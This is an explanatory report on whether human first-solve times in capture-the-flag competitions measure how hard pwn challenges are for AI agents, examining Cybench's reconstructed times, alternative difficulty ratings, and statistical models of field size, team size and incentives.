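# Human first-solve time as a measure of difficulty for AI on pwn challenges

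## Pwn challenges, competitions and ways of rating difficulty

In a capture-the-flag competition (CTF), teams hack deliberately vulnerable targets to recover a secret string, the flag, from each one. A challenge's first solve time is the time from its release to the first correct flag from any team, which competitors call "first blood". Since 2024, researchers who test AI models have used first solve times to estimate how hard a hacking task is for a model. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 40 tasks from four competitions, popularised the idea.

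Pwn challenges are a category of CTF task in which the player exploits a flaw in a compiled program to take control of it or read its secrets. The category is also called binary exploitation. A binary is a program in the form a machine runs, rather than the source code people write. "Pwn" is hacker slang that comes from "owning" a service.

### How a competition works

Most CTFs follow the jeopardy format, in which organisers publish a set of independent challenges and teams solve them for points in more or less any order. Janse van Rensburg and Baker (2021), in *CTF Events*, a study for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, examined records of 879 competitions held since 2015 and found that more than 87% used this format. In the main alternative, attack-defence, teams protect their own machines while attacking everyone else's. Most events last a day or a few days. Some limit team size,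 and team members often divide the challenges among themselves and work on several at once.

A jeopardy challenge consists of files to download, a remote server to attack, or both. The flag usually has a published format, such as the competition's name followed by text in braces, so a team knows at once that it has succeeded, and the scoring system can check the answer without a judge. This also makes CTF tasks convenient for testing AI models.

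Besides pwn, the usual categories are cryptography, web security, reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), forensics (recovering information from files, memory or network traffic) and miscellaneous. Janse van Rensburg and Baker observe that harder events lean towards pwn, web and reverse engineering, because those categories are closest to real attacks. Pwn and reverse engineering both involve compiled programs, but in a reverse engineering challenge the flag is typically somewhere in the downloaded file, so there is no server to break into.

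### What a pwn challenge asks for

Suppose a program on the organisers' server asks visitors for their name and has room in memory for 32 characters, but its programmer forgot to check the length of the answer. A player who studies the program notices the omission and sends a much longer name. The extra characters overwrite memory that the program needs for something else, and the program crashes. The organisers have set it up to print the flag when this happens. This example, adapted from Janse van Rensburg and Baker, is about as simple as a pwn challenge gets. In harder challenges, crashing the program isn't enough, and the player has to take control of it.

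Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* presents a difficulty score from a company that tests AI models for dangerous hacking abilities. It divides solving a challenge into three steps: analysing the code, discovering the vulnerability, and developing an exploit, which is the input or script that takes advantage of the flaw. A pwn challenge normally has a fourth step, running the exploit against the remote server. Players may have a copy of the program to practise on, but the real flag is on the server.

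Any of these steps can make a challenge difficult. A simple flaw takes longer to find in 50,000 lines of code than in 50. A flaw that is easy to see may be hard to exploit, particularly if the organisers compiled the program with protections against memory errors. Organisers also control how much the player sees. In easier pwn challenges they provide the source code or the compiled program, and in the hardest they provide only a connection to the server.

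### How an AI model attempts a challenge

A language model on its own only produces text. To attempt a CTF task, it has to run as an agent, using tools in a loop, usually through a command line. In Cybench, the model reads the task description and writes a command. Software runs the command in an isolated environment with security tools and adds the output to the text the model reads before writing its next command. The run ends when the agent submits an answer or reaches the step limit. A correct flag scores 1 and anything else scores 0.

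A score of zero doesn't show whether an agent found the flaw but failed to exploit it, or never understood the program. Zhang and colleagues therefore also wrote subtasks, which are short questions that lead towards the flag. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes a scale of partial credit that runs from finding the vulnerability to achieving an attacker's goal. Human competitors had no subtasks to guide them, so only unguided attempts at the whole challenge are directly comparable with a first solve time.

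A model's results also vary from run to run, so evaluators report either the best of several attempts, which indicates whether the model can solve the task at all, or the average, which indicates how reliably it does so. The choice can change a model's score. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench (five tasks) with one attempt per task, and 17.5% (seven tasks) when Zhang and colleagues took the best of three attempts with the same agent design. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 17.5% both times. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports averages over five or ten runs.

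The token budget limits how much text a model may read and write in one attempt, and so how long the agent can work. Tokens are words or fragments of words. The first Cybench agents had 15 steps per task, with at most 6,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) drew on runs of 71 CTF tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens per attempt and five attempts per task. In those runs, the agent learned whether it had succeeded and could keep trying if it had not. Success rates from these two set-ups are barely comparable.

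AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and that newer models gained more from the increase than older ones. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. A run at the upper limit cost around $10 on average. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on Cybench also rises with tokens and money spent, though far from uniformly.

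Token budgets affect any comparison with human time, because tasks that take people longer tend to use more tokens. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents ...*, AISI found this pattern across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, with agents using thousands of tokens on a one-minute task and millions on a one-hour task. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a model that seems to have reached the limit of its ability may only have run out of tokens. The link is weak for individual tasks. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared experts' difficulty ratings with token use on 500 software tasks and found a rank correlation of only 0.32. Some tasks that experts rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

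### Six ways to rate a challenge

To say that a model solves easy challenges and fails hard ones, an evaluator needs a difficulty rating that does not come from the model. Six kinds of rating are in use.

| Rating | Who decides | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Author's points or label | The author, before release | None |
| Falling points | The competing teams, through the organiser's formula | Number of solves, formula settings |
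| Share of teams solving | The competing teams | Number of solves, number of teams |
| First solve time | The fastest team | Release time, time of the first correct flag |
| Timed expert baseline | One or a few skilled people | A timed attempt at each task |
| SOLVE score | An assessor who knows the solution | The challenge, its solution, a checklist |

The easiest way to rate a challenge's difficulty is to have its author assign points. NYU CTF Bench, a benchmark built from a university-run competition, rates its tasks this way on a scale from 1 to 500. AISI's four levels for its CTF tasks, from "technical non-expert" to "expert", also rely on judgement. Authors already know the trick, so they have to guess how long a stranger will need to find it, and the guess can be badly off. Points also aren't comparable between competitions, since a challenge worth 500 points in one may be worth 200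 in another.

Falling points are the organisers' own remedy. CTFd, a platform for running competitions, introduced them to reduce the harm when designers misjudge difficulty. Under the rule in CTFd's *Dynamic Value*, a challenge with initial value I, minimum M and decay D is worth, after n solves,

value = I − (I − M) × n² / D²

rounded up, and never less than M. With an initial value of 500, a minimum of 100 and a decay of 50, the challenge is worth 484 points after 10 solves, 400 after 25 and 100 after 50. Other organisers use other curves. The rule in SHEcurity CTF's *Scoring Formula* takes off a flat 10 points per solve down to a floor of 100, which would leave the same challenge at roughly 250 points after 25 solves. The points are only the solve count in another form, then, and a formula with a floor also throws information away, since every challenge that has reached the floor looks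 equally easy.

A simpler measure is the solve count, or the share of teams that solved the challenge. The share depends on which teams are counted. Irregular reports that 2,073 teams registered for DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian competition, and that 1,424 of them solved at least one challenge. If 142 teams solved a challenge, that would be 7% of the first number and 10% of the second, and neither percentage shows how many teams opened it. Both measures also give the same rating to any two challenges that nobody solved, even if one is far harder.

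First solve time separates hard challenges better, provided that somebody solved them, but it reflects only one team's performance. Irregular lists several factors that can distort it. Teams choose when to start a challenge based on its points, their own specialities and their time zone. Some of the time may be spent running the exploit, as when it works only once in many tries and has to be run repeatedly. Competitions also attract teams of different skill, and Irregular concludes that solution times from different events cannot be reliably compared. That objection applies to Cybench, which puts four competitions on one scale. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that first solve time depends on the competition.

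Timing a skilled person on the task under set conditions removes most of these distortions. These timed baselines are expensive, especially for long tasks, where they are most valuable. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports timed baselines for over a third of the tasks in its suite and expert estimates of how long the rest would take. The suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few of those have human baselines. A different expert might also have been faster or slower. AISI still prefers human times because it considers them more objective than the alternatives, but it notes that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly and complete others that people find hard.

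Irregular's SOLVE (Scoring Obstacle Levels in Vulnerabilities and Exploits) is meant to make judgements of difficulty more consistent. An assessor answers questions about a challenge under four headings: code analysis, vulnerability discovery, exploit development and expert knowledge. The questions include how long the code is, how many kinds of flaw the solution involves and how many techniques the exploit needs. Each heading gets a score from 0 to 10, and a formula combines the four so that the total stays close to the highest of them. A challenge with one very hard step therefore counts as hard even if the rest is easy. Challenges that score below 4 are meant for newcomers to security research, those from 4 to 6.9 for experienced researchers, those from 7 to 8.9 for experts, and those at 9 and above for people with top skills.

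Irregular tested the SOLVE score on 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, in pwn, reverse engineering, web and cryptography. It compared measures using R², the share of the variation in one that a straight-line fit on the other accounts for. R² was 0.83 between SOLVE and the logarithm of the solve count, 0.79 between SOLVE and the challenge author's label, and 0.72 between SOLVE and the logarithm of first solve time. The two behavioural measures, solve count and first solve time, agreed more closely with each other, at 0.88. These values are high for a checklist and suggest that all the ratings partly measure the same thing. However, the sample was small and spread across four categories, so it provides very little evidence about pwn alone. One challenge was never solved, and Irregular set its first solve time to 48 hours, the length of the competition.

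Version 0.5 of SOLVE, the public preview, covers only challenges in which the solver has access to the code. This excludes the hardest style of pwn challenge, which gives the solver only a connection to a server. The assessor must also know the flaw and the intended solution in detail, which makes scoring slow, and two assessors may disagree.

### Why evaluators turned to first solve time

For a team building a benchmark in 2024, first solve time had clear advantages over these alternatives. Unlike author points, which reflect how someone expected people to perform, it is based on how they performed in competition. Zhang and colleagues call it objective for this reason, and add that teams are motivated to be quick because first blood brings prestige and often prizes or extra points. CTF Wiki's *CTF Competition Types* describes bonuses for the first three teams to solve a challenge as general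 practice in jeopardy events.

First-solve times are also free. Hacking-Lab's *TEC CTF 2022* reports that a bot posted every first blood to a chat channel at a European qualifying event in October 2022. A benchmark author can often collect such messages afterwards, or work out the times from other competition records, without hiring anyone.

First solve time also has the advantage of being measured in familiar units, whereas few people outside the field can interpret a 500-point rating. When Zhang and colleagues wanted to compare Cybench with the NYU benchmark, the NYU points gave them no reference, so they looked for a Cybench task comparable to one with the top NYU rating and found one with a first solve time of 45 minutes. First solve times for Cybench tasks run from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, a 747-fold range, and are spaced fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

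## How first solve times are recovered from competition records

Competitions do not always publish first solve times. For Cybench, Zhang and colleagues reconstructed them after the events. The method varied by competition because each organiser had left different records. The table summarises the methods described in an appendix to their paper. Discord is a chat service where organisers post announcements, and a wave is a batch of challenges that they release together, sometimes hours after the competition has begun.

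| Competition | Tasks | Teams | Source of the solve time | Start of the clock | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack The Box, Cyber Apocalypse 2024 | 17 | 4,493 | Timestamps of the eight teams that solved everything | Start of the competition | Too long if another team was faster |
| SekaiCTF 2022 and 2023 | 12 | 981 | Automated Discord messages | Release of the challenge's wave | Probably small |
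| GlacierCTF 2023 | 9 | 831 | Automated Discord messages | Start of the competition | Probably small |
| HKCERT CTF 2022 | 2 | 500+ | Announcements written by hand | Start of the competition, or an assumed wave | Minutes, possibly hours |

### The four competitions

The largest group of tasks comes from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking courses and competitions. Its website showed when each team solved each challenge, but not which team was first. Zhang and colleagues looked up the eight teams that had solved every challenge, copied their timestamps by hand, and took the earliest one for each challenge. They then subtracted the competition's start time from each, because they had found no sign that the organisers released challenges in waves.

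A team outside those eight may have been faster, so all 17 times are upper bounds on the true first solve time. The bound is probably tight for a hard challenge, because few other teams solved it, but it may be loose for an easy one. Thousands of teams could have solved an easy challenge first, while the eight had 67 challenges to divide among their members. Loose bounds on easy challenges matter because seven of the eleven quickest tasks in Cybench come from this competition, and without guidance the models that Zhang and colleagues tested solved no tasks outside those eleven.

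The Hack The Box times are also in whole minutes. This makes little difference for Flecks of Gold, which took 6 hours 8 minutes. But if the website dropped the seconds, Loot Stash, listed at 2 minutes, could have taken almost 3, which is nearly 50% longer.

Even the number of teams is uncertain. The figure of 4,493 comes from CTFtime, a site that lists competitions and their results. *Cyber Apocalypse 2024 event recap* (panawesome, 2024) gives the organisers' own count as 5,730 teams. *Hack The Box Cyber Apocalypse 2024*, by a participant, forbytten, gives 5,694 teams and 12,965 players. The CTFtime figure may leave out teams that registered but never scored.

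SekaiCTF left better records. During both editions, automated messages on Discord announced the first solve of every challenge. The organisers released challenges in several waves, and the same channel recorded the release times, so Zhang and colleagues could subtract each challenge's release time from the time of its first solve. Without that correction, a challenge released 12 hours into the event and solved an hour later would have a first solve time of 13 hours. The table's count of 981 teams is for the 2023 edition, as the final ranking in *SekaiCTF 2023 Writeup* confirms, but four of the 12 tasks come from 2022, when a different set of teams competed.

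For GlacierCTF, Zhang and colleagues again had automated messages, along with an announcement that challenges would not be released in waves, so they only had to subtract the competition's start time. These nine times and those from SekaiCTF are probably the most reliable in the benchmark, and the paper gives both sets to the second.

Cybench's two pwn tasks have first solve times of different quality. Delulu, from Hack The Box, has a time of 1 hour 15 minutes, which is an upper bound. Network Tools, from SekaiCTF 2023, has a time of 42 minutes 31 seconds, measured from its release. One of the paper's results tables lists Network Tools at 33 minutes, while all the others list 42. This is almost certainly a small copying error, but anyone who uses that table will understate the time for one of the two pwn tasks.

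HKCERT CTF 2022 had no automated record of first solves, and staff posted announcements by hand. Thirty-two minutes after the start, they announced that ten teams had solved a challenge called Back to the Past, and Zhang and colleagues used 32 minutes as its first solve time. The first of the ten teams must have finished earlier, perhaps much earlier. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the announcements probably came with some delay, because several teams are unlikely to have solved a challenge at the same second.

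### A worked example: MOTP

The other HKCERT task, MOTP, has the least certain time in Cybench. It is a web challenge with a login page that asks for several one-time passwords. The page's code contains the username and password, and a programming error lets players bypass the one-time passwords.

The competition began at 6 pm Hong Kong time on 11 November 2022, according to *HKCERT CTF 2022 Writeups*, a participant's page. At 10:52 pm, 4 hours and 52 minutes later, the organisers announced that four teams had solved MOTP. They had released a second wave of challenges at 10 pm without specifying which challenges were in it. Zhang and colleagues assumed that MOTP was in the second wave, noting that the organisers had labelled it "easy", and recorded a first solve time of 52 minutes.

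The assumption is sensible. HKCERT's *Hong Kong Cyber Security New Generation Capture the Flag Challenge 2022* (2022) reports 434 teams and about 1,200 players, and an easy challenge would probably not go unsolved for nearly five hours with that many people competing. Four solves in a single announcement also fit a challenge that had just been released. But no direct evidence supports the assumption, and it makes the first solve time depend partly on the label, which is the kind of guess that first solve time was supposed to replace.

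If MOTP was in fact available from the start, its first solve time was up to 292 minutes instead of 52. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of time counts as one step, the task would move by

log₂(292 ÷ 52) ≈ 2.5 doublings.

First solve times in Cybench span about 9.5 doublings, so this one assumption shifts MOTP by roughly a quarter of the scale. MOTP would move from 21st to 35th of the 40 tasks, ranked from shortest to longest first solve time, making it the sixth-hardest instead of an average one.

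The recorded time could also be too long. If MOTP came out in the second wave, the first team solved it in 20 minutes, and staff announced the solve half an hour later, the recorded time would be about 1.4 doublings too high.

A single task's first solve time can become a headline result. The leaderboard on the Cybench website lists the most difficult task each model solved, measured by first solve time. GPT-4o solved MOTP with the help of subtasks in the first round of tests, so its entry for guided runs was 52 minutes. The other reading of the same announcement would have made it 4 hours and 52 minutes. Zhang and colleagues caution that this result is hard to compare with the others because the task comes from a different competition.

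Scores that combine many tasks are less sensitive to a change in one first solve time. Zhang and colleagues also calculated a score that weights each task by the base-2 logarithm of its first solve time in minutes. GPT-4o's weighted guided score was 9.6%. Replacing 52 minutes with 292 raises it to about 10.6%.

An error of a given length matters less for tasks that took longer. A four-hour error amounts to 2.5 doublings for MOTP but only about 0.2 for Robust CBC, the longest task. For the shortest tasks, a one-minute error can matter more than a four-hour error does for Robust CBC.

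### When the winning team started

Even exact release and first-solve times don't show when the team started working on the challenge. If a team spends the first three hours after a challenge's release on other challenges, then solves it in 20 minutes before any other team does, the first solve time is 3 hours and 20 minutes. Most of that time has nothing to do with the challenge's difficulty. The problem is worse when there are few teams or many challenges, because in a large field some strong team will usually start each challenge at once.

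Three cryptography tasks from SekaiCTF 2022 may show this effect. The organisers' archive, Project SEKAI's *SekaiCTF 2022* (2022), lists how many teams solved each challenge.

| Task | Organisers' label | Teams that solved it | First solve time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EZMaze | Hard | 11 | 3 h 24 min |
| Robust CBC | Expert | 10 | 24 h 54 min |
| Diffecient | Hard | 7 | 7 h 34 min |

Robust CBC has the longest first solve time in Cybench, seven times that of EZMaze, although almost as many teams solved it. It may need more work, as the organisers' label suggests, or teams may have left it until the second day. We cannot tell from the release and solve times how much of the wait was due to difficulty.

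Competitors don't all start when the clock does, either. HKCERT (2022) told participants in a leaflet for the Hong Kong competition that they could join at any time during the 48 hours. Anthropic's model Claude started a Hack The Box contest 32 minutes late because the researcher responsible for launching it was moving into a new apartment. Anthropic knew the length of the delay, so it was able to correct for it later by plotting the results as if Claude had started on time. Nobody knows how late the human teams behind Cybench's times started, if they did.

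Teams' own accounts rarely show when they started a challenge. In ctf.gg's *BlockCTF 2024 100% Speedrun WR (7:38:22)* (2024), the winners of a one-day competition list when they solved each challenge. A pwn challenge called "echo" appears at 05:34, after a welcome task at 00:10. Both times are measured from the start of the event, so they don't show when anyone began work on "echo".

The same problem affects statistics for whole competitions. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that the median time to solve a challenge, measured from the start of the event, had fallen by 737 minutes, or just over 12 hours, by 2026. The median would fall if teams worked faster, but also if they started each challenge sooner because they had finished the others or had AI agents working on several at once. A platform can instead measure from when a team first opens a challenge, as Hack The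 Box has done in another contest, but none of the four competitions in Cybench provided such a record.

### How many people worked on it

A first solve time also doesn't show how much labour went into the solution. Cyber Apocalypse 2024 allowed teams of up to 20 people, while forbytten entered alone. The team that solved Delulu in 75 minutes may have had one member working on it, or several. If a full team of 20 had worked on it from the start, the total would have been 25 hours of labour. The actual total was probably far less, since the team had 66 other challenges to solve.

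A team's public page on a competition site, such as *Project Sekai*'s on the UMassCTF site, lists the team's members and scores, and the challenges it solved, with the category, points and time of each solve. It doesn't show who worked on each challenge or for how long. Usually one member submits the flag, and the scoring system doesn't record who else helped.

First solve time is a poor estimate of working time, the time people spend on a challenge. It can be too long because it includes time spent on other challenges, and too short because several people may work on the same challenge at once. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out for any particular task.

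### Challenges that nobody solved

A challenge that no team solves has no first solve time. In *UMass CTF 2022 Postmortem* (2022), an organiser reports that 314 teams solved at least one challenge and that teams captured 23 of the 26 flags. The event overlapped with four other competitions, which drew some teams away. The record shows only that no team in this field solved the remaining three challenges while they were available, which was at most 48 hours.

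When nobody solves a challenge before a 48-hour competition ends, statisticians call its first solve time censored, because measurement stopped before the true value was reached. An analyst can record the time as "more than 48 hours", enter 48 hours as if somebody had solved the challenge at the last moment, or drop the challenge. Entering 48 hours makes the hardest challenges look easier than they were, and dropping them removes them from the scale.

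Cybench contains only challenges with a recorded first solve time, so its scale stops at what some human team solved in a competition lasting a weekend or a few days. Luck can also decide whether a very hard challenge has a recorded time. At SekaiCTF 2022, only one team solved a web challenge called Obligatory Calc. If that team had stopped early, the challenge would have been equally difficult but would have had no first solve time.

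The method used for Cyber Apocalypse 2024 worked only because eight teams solved every challenge. At SekaiCTF 2023, no team did, so the same method would have produced no times. The winning team solved 35 of 42 challenges, so using only its record would have left seven without times, though other teams may have solved some of those.

### Recovering the records later

Popular open-source software for running competitions usually makes event logs and submission times available for automatic download. A researcher could in principle collect thousands of first solve times this way, but most old competition sites are missing or inaccessible because organisers rent servers for a weekend and have little reason to keep paying for them afterwards. The surviving records are mainly the source code of the challenges, written solutions and summary tables. Project SEKAI's table for 2022, for example, lists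 each challenge's author, difficulty label and number of solves, but not the time of the first solve or the wave.

Chat messages have lasted longer, so Cybench relies on them for 23 of its 40 first-solve times. They are available only while the organisers keep the server open, and someone has to match each message to the right challenge and release. Some organisers publish the release round of every challenge along with the code, and such a list would have settled the question of MOTP.

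Reconstructing first solve times from other people's notes can introduce new errors. *SekaiCTF 2023 Writeup* gives the start of the competition as midnight UTC on 26 August 2023, whereas pwn.college's *SekaiCTF 2023*, an archive of the challenges on a teaching site, gives 4 pm UTC on 25 August. One of them probably gives a local time mislabelled as UTC, since midnight in Hong Kong or Singapore is 4 pm UTC on the previous day. If the earlier start is correct, a researcher who used the later one would record a challenge first solved after ten hours as taking two. A challenge first solved after 42 minutes would appear to have been solved before the competition began, which would reveal the mistake.

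## What the fastest team's time measures: field size, team size and pressure

A first solve time is the fastest among hundreds or thousands of teams, so it depends on how many teams compete as well as on how hard the challenge is. A typical team takes longer, often several times as long. Probability theory can give a rough estimate of how much longer, based on assumptions about how solve times vary between teams.

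### The fastest of N teams

Randomised algorithms pose the same problem because their running time varies from run to run. If several processors run such an algorithm at once and all stop when one finds the answer, the time needed is the shortest of the separate running times. Truchet, Richoux and Codognet (2012) derived a formula for this case in *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms*, and it also applies to a hacking competition.

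Let F(t) be the share of teams that would solve a challenge within time t if they all worked on it from the start. The chance that a given team has not solved it by then is 1 − F(t). If N teams work independently, the chance that none of them has solved it is N such terms multiplied together:

P(no solve by time t) = (1 − F(t))^N

The median first solve time is the time at which this chance equals one half. Solving for F(t) gives

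F(t) = 1 − 2^(−1/N)

With 1,000 teams, the right-hand side is about 0.0007, so the first solve typically comes when only about one team in 1,400 would be expected to have finished.

Converting this into minutes requires a distribution of solving times. A common choice for durations is the log-normal, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, so a few teams take very long. Suppose the median team needs 4 hours and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the times is 0.8. About two-thirds of teams would then need between 1 hour 48 minutes and 8 hours 54 minutes. The median first-solve time would be about 33 minutes with 100 teams, 19 minutes with 1,000, and 13 minutes with 4,493, the size of the largest field in Cybench.

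The table gives the median first solve time in minutes for the same 4-hour challenge, with narrower and wider spreads for comparison. All inputs are illustrative.

| Teams | Log standard deviation 0.4 | Log standard deviation 0.8 | Log standard deviation 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| 10 | 132 | 72 | 40 |
| 100 | 90 | 33 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 67 | 19 | 5 |
| 4,493 | 57 | 13 | 3 |

Adding teams matters less as the field grows. In the middle column, going from 100 to 1,000 teams cuts the time by a little under half. With GlacierCTF's 831 teams, the median would be about 19 minutes, 45% longer than with Hack The Box's 4,493. That difference is about half a doubling, which is small beside the 9.5 doublings that Cybench covers, but it would lengthen the first-solve time of every GlacierCTF task.

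First solve times depend partly on luck. If 1,000 teams could attempt the 4-hour challenge from scratch many times, 80% of the first solves would come between 12 and 25 minutes. Two challenges whose first solve times differ by less than a factor of two may therefore be equally hard, even if every assumption of the model holds.

The choice of distribution matters more. Truchet and colleagues also analysed the exponential distribution, in which the chance of finishing in the next minute never changes and doubling the number of runs halves the expected time. If solving times were exponential with a mean of 4 hours, the fastest of 1,000 teams would need 14 seconds on average, which is too short to download a file and read code.

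A more realistic version adds a minimum solve time. If every team needs 10 minutes plus an exponential wait that averages 230 minutes, the expected first solve with 1,000 teams is at about 10.2 minutes. Doubling the average wait raises it only to about 10.5 minutes. In a large field, the first solve time may therefore mainly measure the shortest possible solve time and depend very little on how long most teams would be stuck.

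Truchet and colleagues tested predictions of this kind on computers and found that they matched the measured speed-ups closely for up to 100 processor cores and to within about 20% for up to 256. The researchers could estimate the distribution by running the same algorithm many times. A competition gives at most one solving time per team, and the first solve depends on the shortest times in the distribution, where there are almost no observations.

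### Teams that are unequal, absent or connected

The model assumes that the teams' solving times are independent, that every team attempts the challenge, and that they all start when it is released, none of which is quite true of a CTF.

Unequal skill is the easiest departure to handle, because F(t) can describe a mixture of strong and weak teams as long as the mixture stays the same when the field grows. But a competition may grow by attracting beginners, who have almost no chance of being first. If 900 beginner teams join 100 experienced ones, the first solve time changes little.

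The number of registered teams therefore overstates the effective size of the field. At DownUnderCTF 2023, nearly a third of registered teams solved nothing. The organisers' *2023 CTF Statistics* (2023) reports that another 199 teams solved only one of the 68 challenges, and that 125 teams submitted only one flag. The top team solved 63 challenges.

Teams that exchange information don't count as independent attempts either. If 1,000 teams formed 100 groups that shared everything, the model would predict 33 minutes instead of 19. Open collusion is probably rare, but teams can also help each other by accident. In a blog post about CTF abuses, Gynvael Coldwind, who had played for close to 20 years, describes how players search a shared challenge server for files left by other teams, where finding a half-finished attack can save them half the work.

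Coldwind also describes players finding challenges before release because the organisers had hidden them only behind guessable links. A team that does this can solve a challenge early, then wait briefly after release before submitting the flag, to avoid suspicion. The recorded time is then much too short and has little to do with how long the solution took.

### Several people on one challenge

A team can be one person or several dozen. Schneider, Neef and Koch (2026), in *Poster*, look back on 20 years of ENOFLAG, a team at the Technical University of Berlin. They report that on-site competitions may limit teams to between five and ten people, while some teams online have 50 members or more. ENOFLAG has often played with over 40 people, many of them beginners. Coldwind says that limits on team size have almost disappeared because organisers cannot detect extra players.

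Putting more people on a challenge shortens its first solve time. In the simplest case, three members of each team work separately on the 4-hour challenge, and the first to finish submits the flag. With 1,000 teams, this is equivalent to 3,000 people competing alone, and the median first solve falls from 19 minutes to 15. But the winning team's members have worked a combined 44 minutes, more than twice as long as a lone winner. Real teammates also exchange ideas, which could save more time, but they may duplicate each other's work.

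How many team members work on a challenge probably depends on how hard it is. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (Cuevas, Hogan and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 17 members of the top five teams at picoCTF 2019, a two-week competition aimed mainly at school students. Members generally took a category each, partly so that two people would not work on the same problem. A specialist who got stuck turned first to a teammate with some knowledge of the category, then to the rest of the team.

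If strong teams elsewhere work this way, an easy challenge usually takes one person's time and a hard one takes several people's, so first-solve times understate the difference in labour. For example, if one person solves an easy challenge in 10 minutes and a team solves a hard one in 10 hours with an average of three people working on it, the first-solve times differ by a factor of 60, but the labour differs by a factor of 180.

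AI agents shorten first-solve times, and since 2025 some of these times may not be human. CyLab Academy's white paper *Skill or Shortcut* describes rapid adoption of AI in competitions during that year. Schneider and colleagues write that teams without AI now have very little chance of winning. At a 2026 competition for company teams, Hack The Box found AI agent accounts in 17 of the top 25 teams, although these accounts submitted only 4.2% of all flags. Cybench largely avoids this problem because its tasks come from competitions held between 2022 and early 2024.

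### Many challenges for one team

Solve times are longer when a team spreads itself over many challenges than when it concentrates on one. A team of five can't start 50 challenges at once, so most of the challenges have to wait.

Specialisation makes some queues longer than others. A team member interviewed by Cuevas and colleagues described an ideal group of five as two people for reverse engineering and pwn, two for web and forensics, and one for everything else. If organisers release five pwn and five reverse engineering challenges together, the two specialists on such a team can start on two of them. The other eight wait until a specialist is free, even if a teammate has nothing to do.

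The effect of late starts depends on how many teams start on time. Suppose 1,000 teams attempt the 4-hour challenge, but 900 of them start at least an hour late. The median first solve is then 33 minutes, the same as if only the other 100 had competed.

In a small field, the delay adds directly to the recorded time. If only ten teams attempt the challenge and all start three hours late, the median first solve rises from 72 minutes to 4 hours 12 minutes. A fixed delay also distorts short tasks more than long ones. Starting three hours late makes 20 minutes of work look ten times as long, but six hours of work only 1.5 times as long.

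Staggered releases reduce the queue because fewer challenges are available at once. Coldwind explains that organisers release challenges every few hours to help small teams and those in other time zones. A challenge released later may therefore have a shorter first-solve time, measured from its release, than it would have had in the crowded opening hour. The time may also be longer if the challenge appears while the strongest teams are asleep.

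### Bonuses, prestige and fatigue

The rewards for first blood make first solve time unrepresentative of ordinary work, although Zhang and colleagues count them in its favour. A team that wants first blood shortens the recorded time by starting at once, putting its best people on the challenge, and submitting the first solution that works.

The incentive to solve a challenge first varies between competitions. A commenter on Coldwind's post says that in gCTF (Google's competition), a challenge loses value for earlier and later solvers alike as more teams solve it. Under that rule, being first brings no extra points unless the organisers add a bonus. MITRE, a US research organisation, rewards speed in its eCTF competition. Under its *Scoring System*, the first team to capture a flag receives the most shares and bonus points, and the number of shares available to later teams falls every hour.

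*Things we will not implement*, from the competition platform rCTF, rules out first-blood bonuses because they reward a convenient time zone, a large team and being available in the opening minute, as well as technical skill. The same objection applies to using first solve time as a measure of difficulty, although which team was first matters less for that purpose. In a large field, if one strong team is asleep, another may be awake, and the recorded time will barely change.

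Fatigue increases solve times, mostly for hard challenges, because teams solve the easy ones in the first hours. *seetf 2023* describes how sahuang, a member of the winning team at SEETF 2023, spent at least 30 hours on different challenges, sometimes solving them and sometimes only helping or reading. A challenge that takes such a player six hours late in the event might have taken less time on the first morning. Correcting for this would require knowing who worked when and how much they had slept.

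### Flags that teams hold back

First solve time depends on when a team submits a flag, and teams sometimes have a reason to hold flags back, which players call flag hoarding. In a comment on Coldwind's post, a player called StalkR describes a team that leads by a small margin but has secretly solved many more challenges. Its rivals think the contest is close. When the second-placed team overtakes it, the leader submits another flag and regains first place.

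Some organisers have made rules against hoarding flags. MITRE says its first-capture bonus is meant to discourage it, and Hack Club FERI's *Rules*, for a competition between individuals, ban it. StalkR suggests releasing challenges gradually, so that a team has to submit some flags before it sees more. These measures don't show how often hoarding happens.

Hoarding can only make the recorded first-solve time too long, and only by the time until another team submits the same flag. In the 4-hour example with 1,000 teams, the second-fastest team has a median time of 23 minutes, so a hoarder would typically delay the recorded solve by about 4 minutes. With ten teams, the fastest and second-fastest teams have median times of 72 and 109 minutes, so the delay would be about 37 minutes. The error can be largest on a very hard challenge that only one team can solve, because that team can wait until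 the last minute of the competition to submit.

First-blood bonuses encourage teams to rush, which makes times less typical of ordinary work, but they also usefully discourage teams from withholding a solution.

### When the scale survives

None of this necessarily makes first solve time useless for ranking tasks. In the log-normal model, the median first solve time is

t = m × exp(−σ × z)

where m is the median team's time, σ is the log standard deviation, and z depends only on the number of teams. For 1,000 teams, z is about 3.2. If σ is 0.8 for every challenge, each first solve time is about one-thirteenth of the corresponding median time.

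If the median team's time is a constant multiple of the first solve time, both measures give the same ranking of challenges and the same ratios between them. Growth rates are also the same, so if the longest challenge that AI models can solve doubles in first solve time every six months, it also doubles in median team time every six months.

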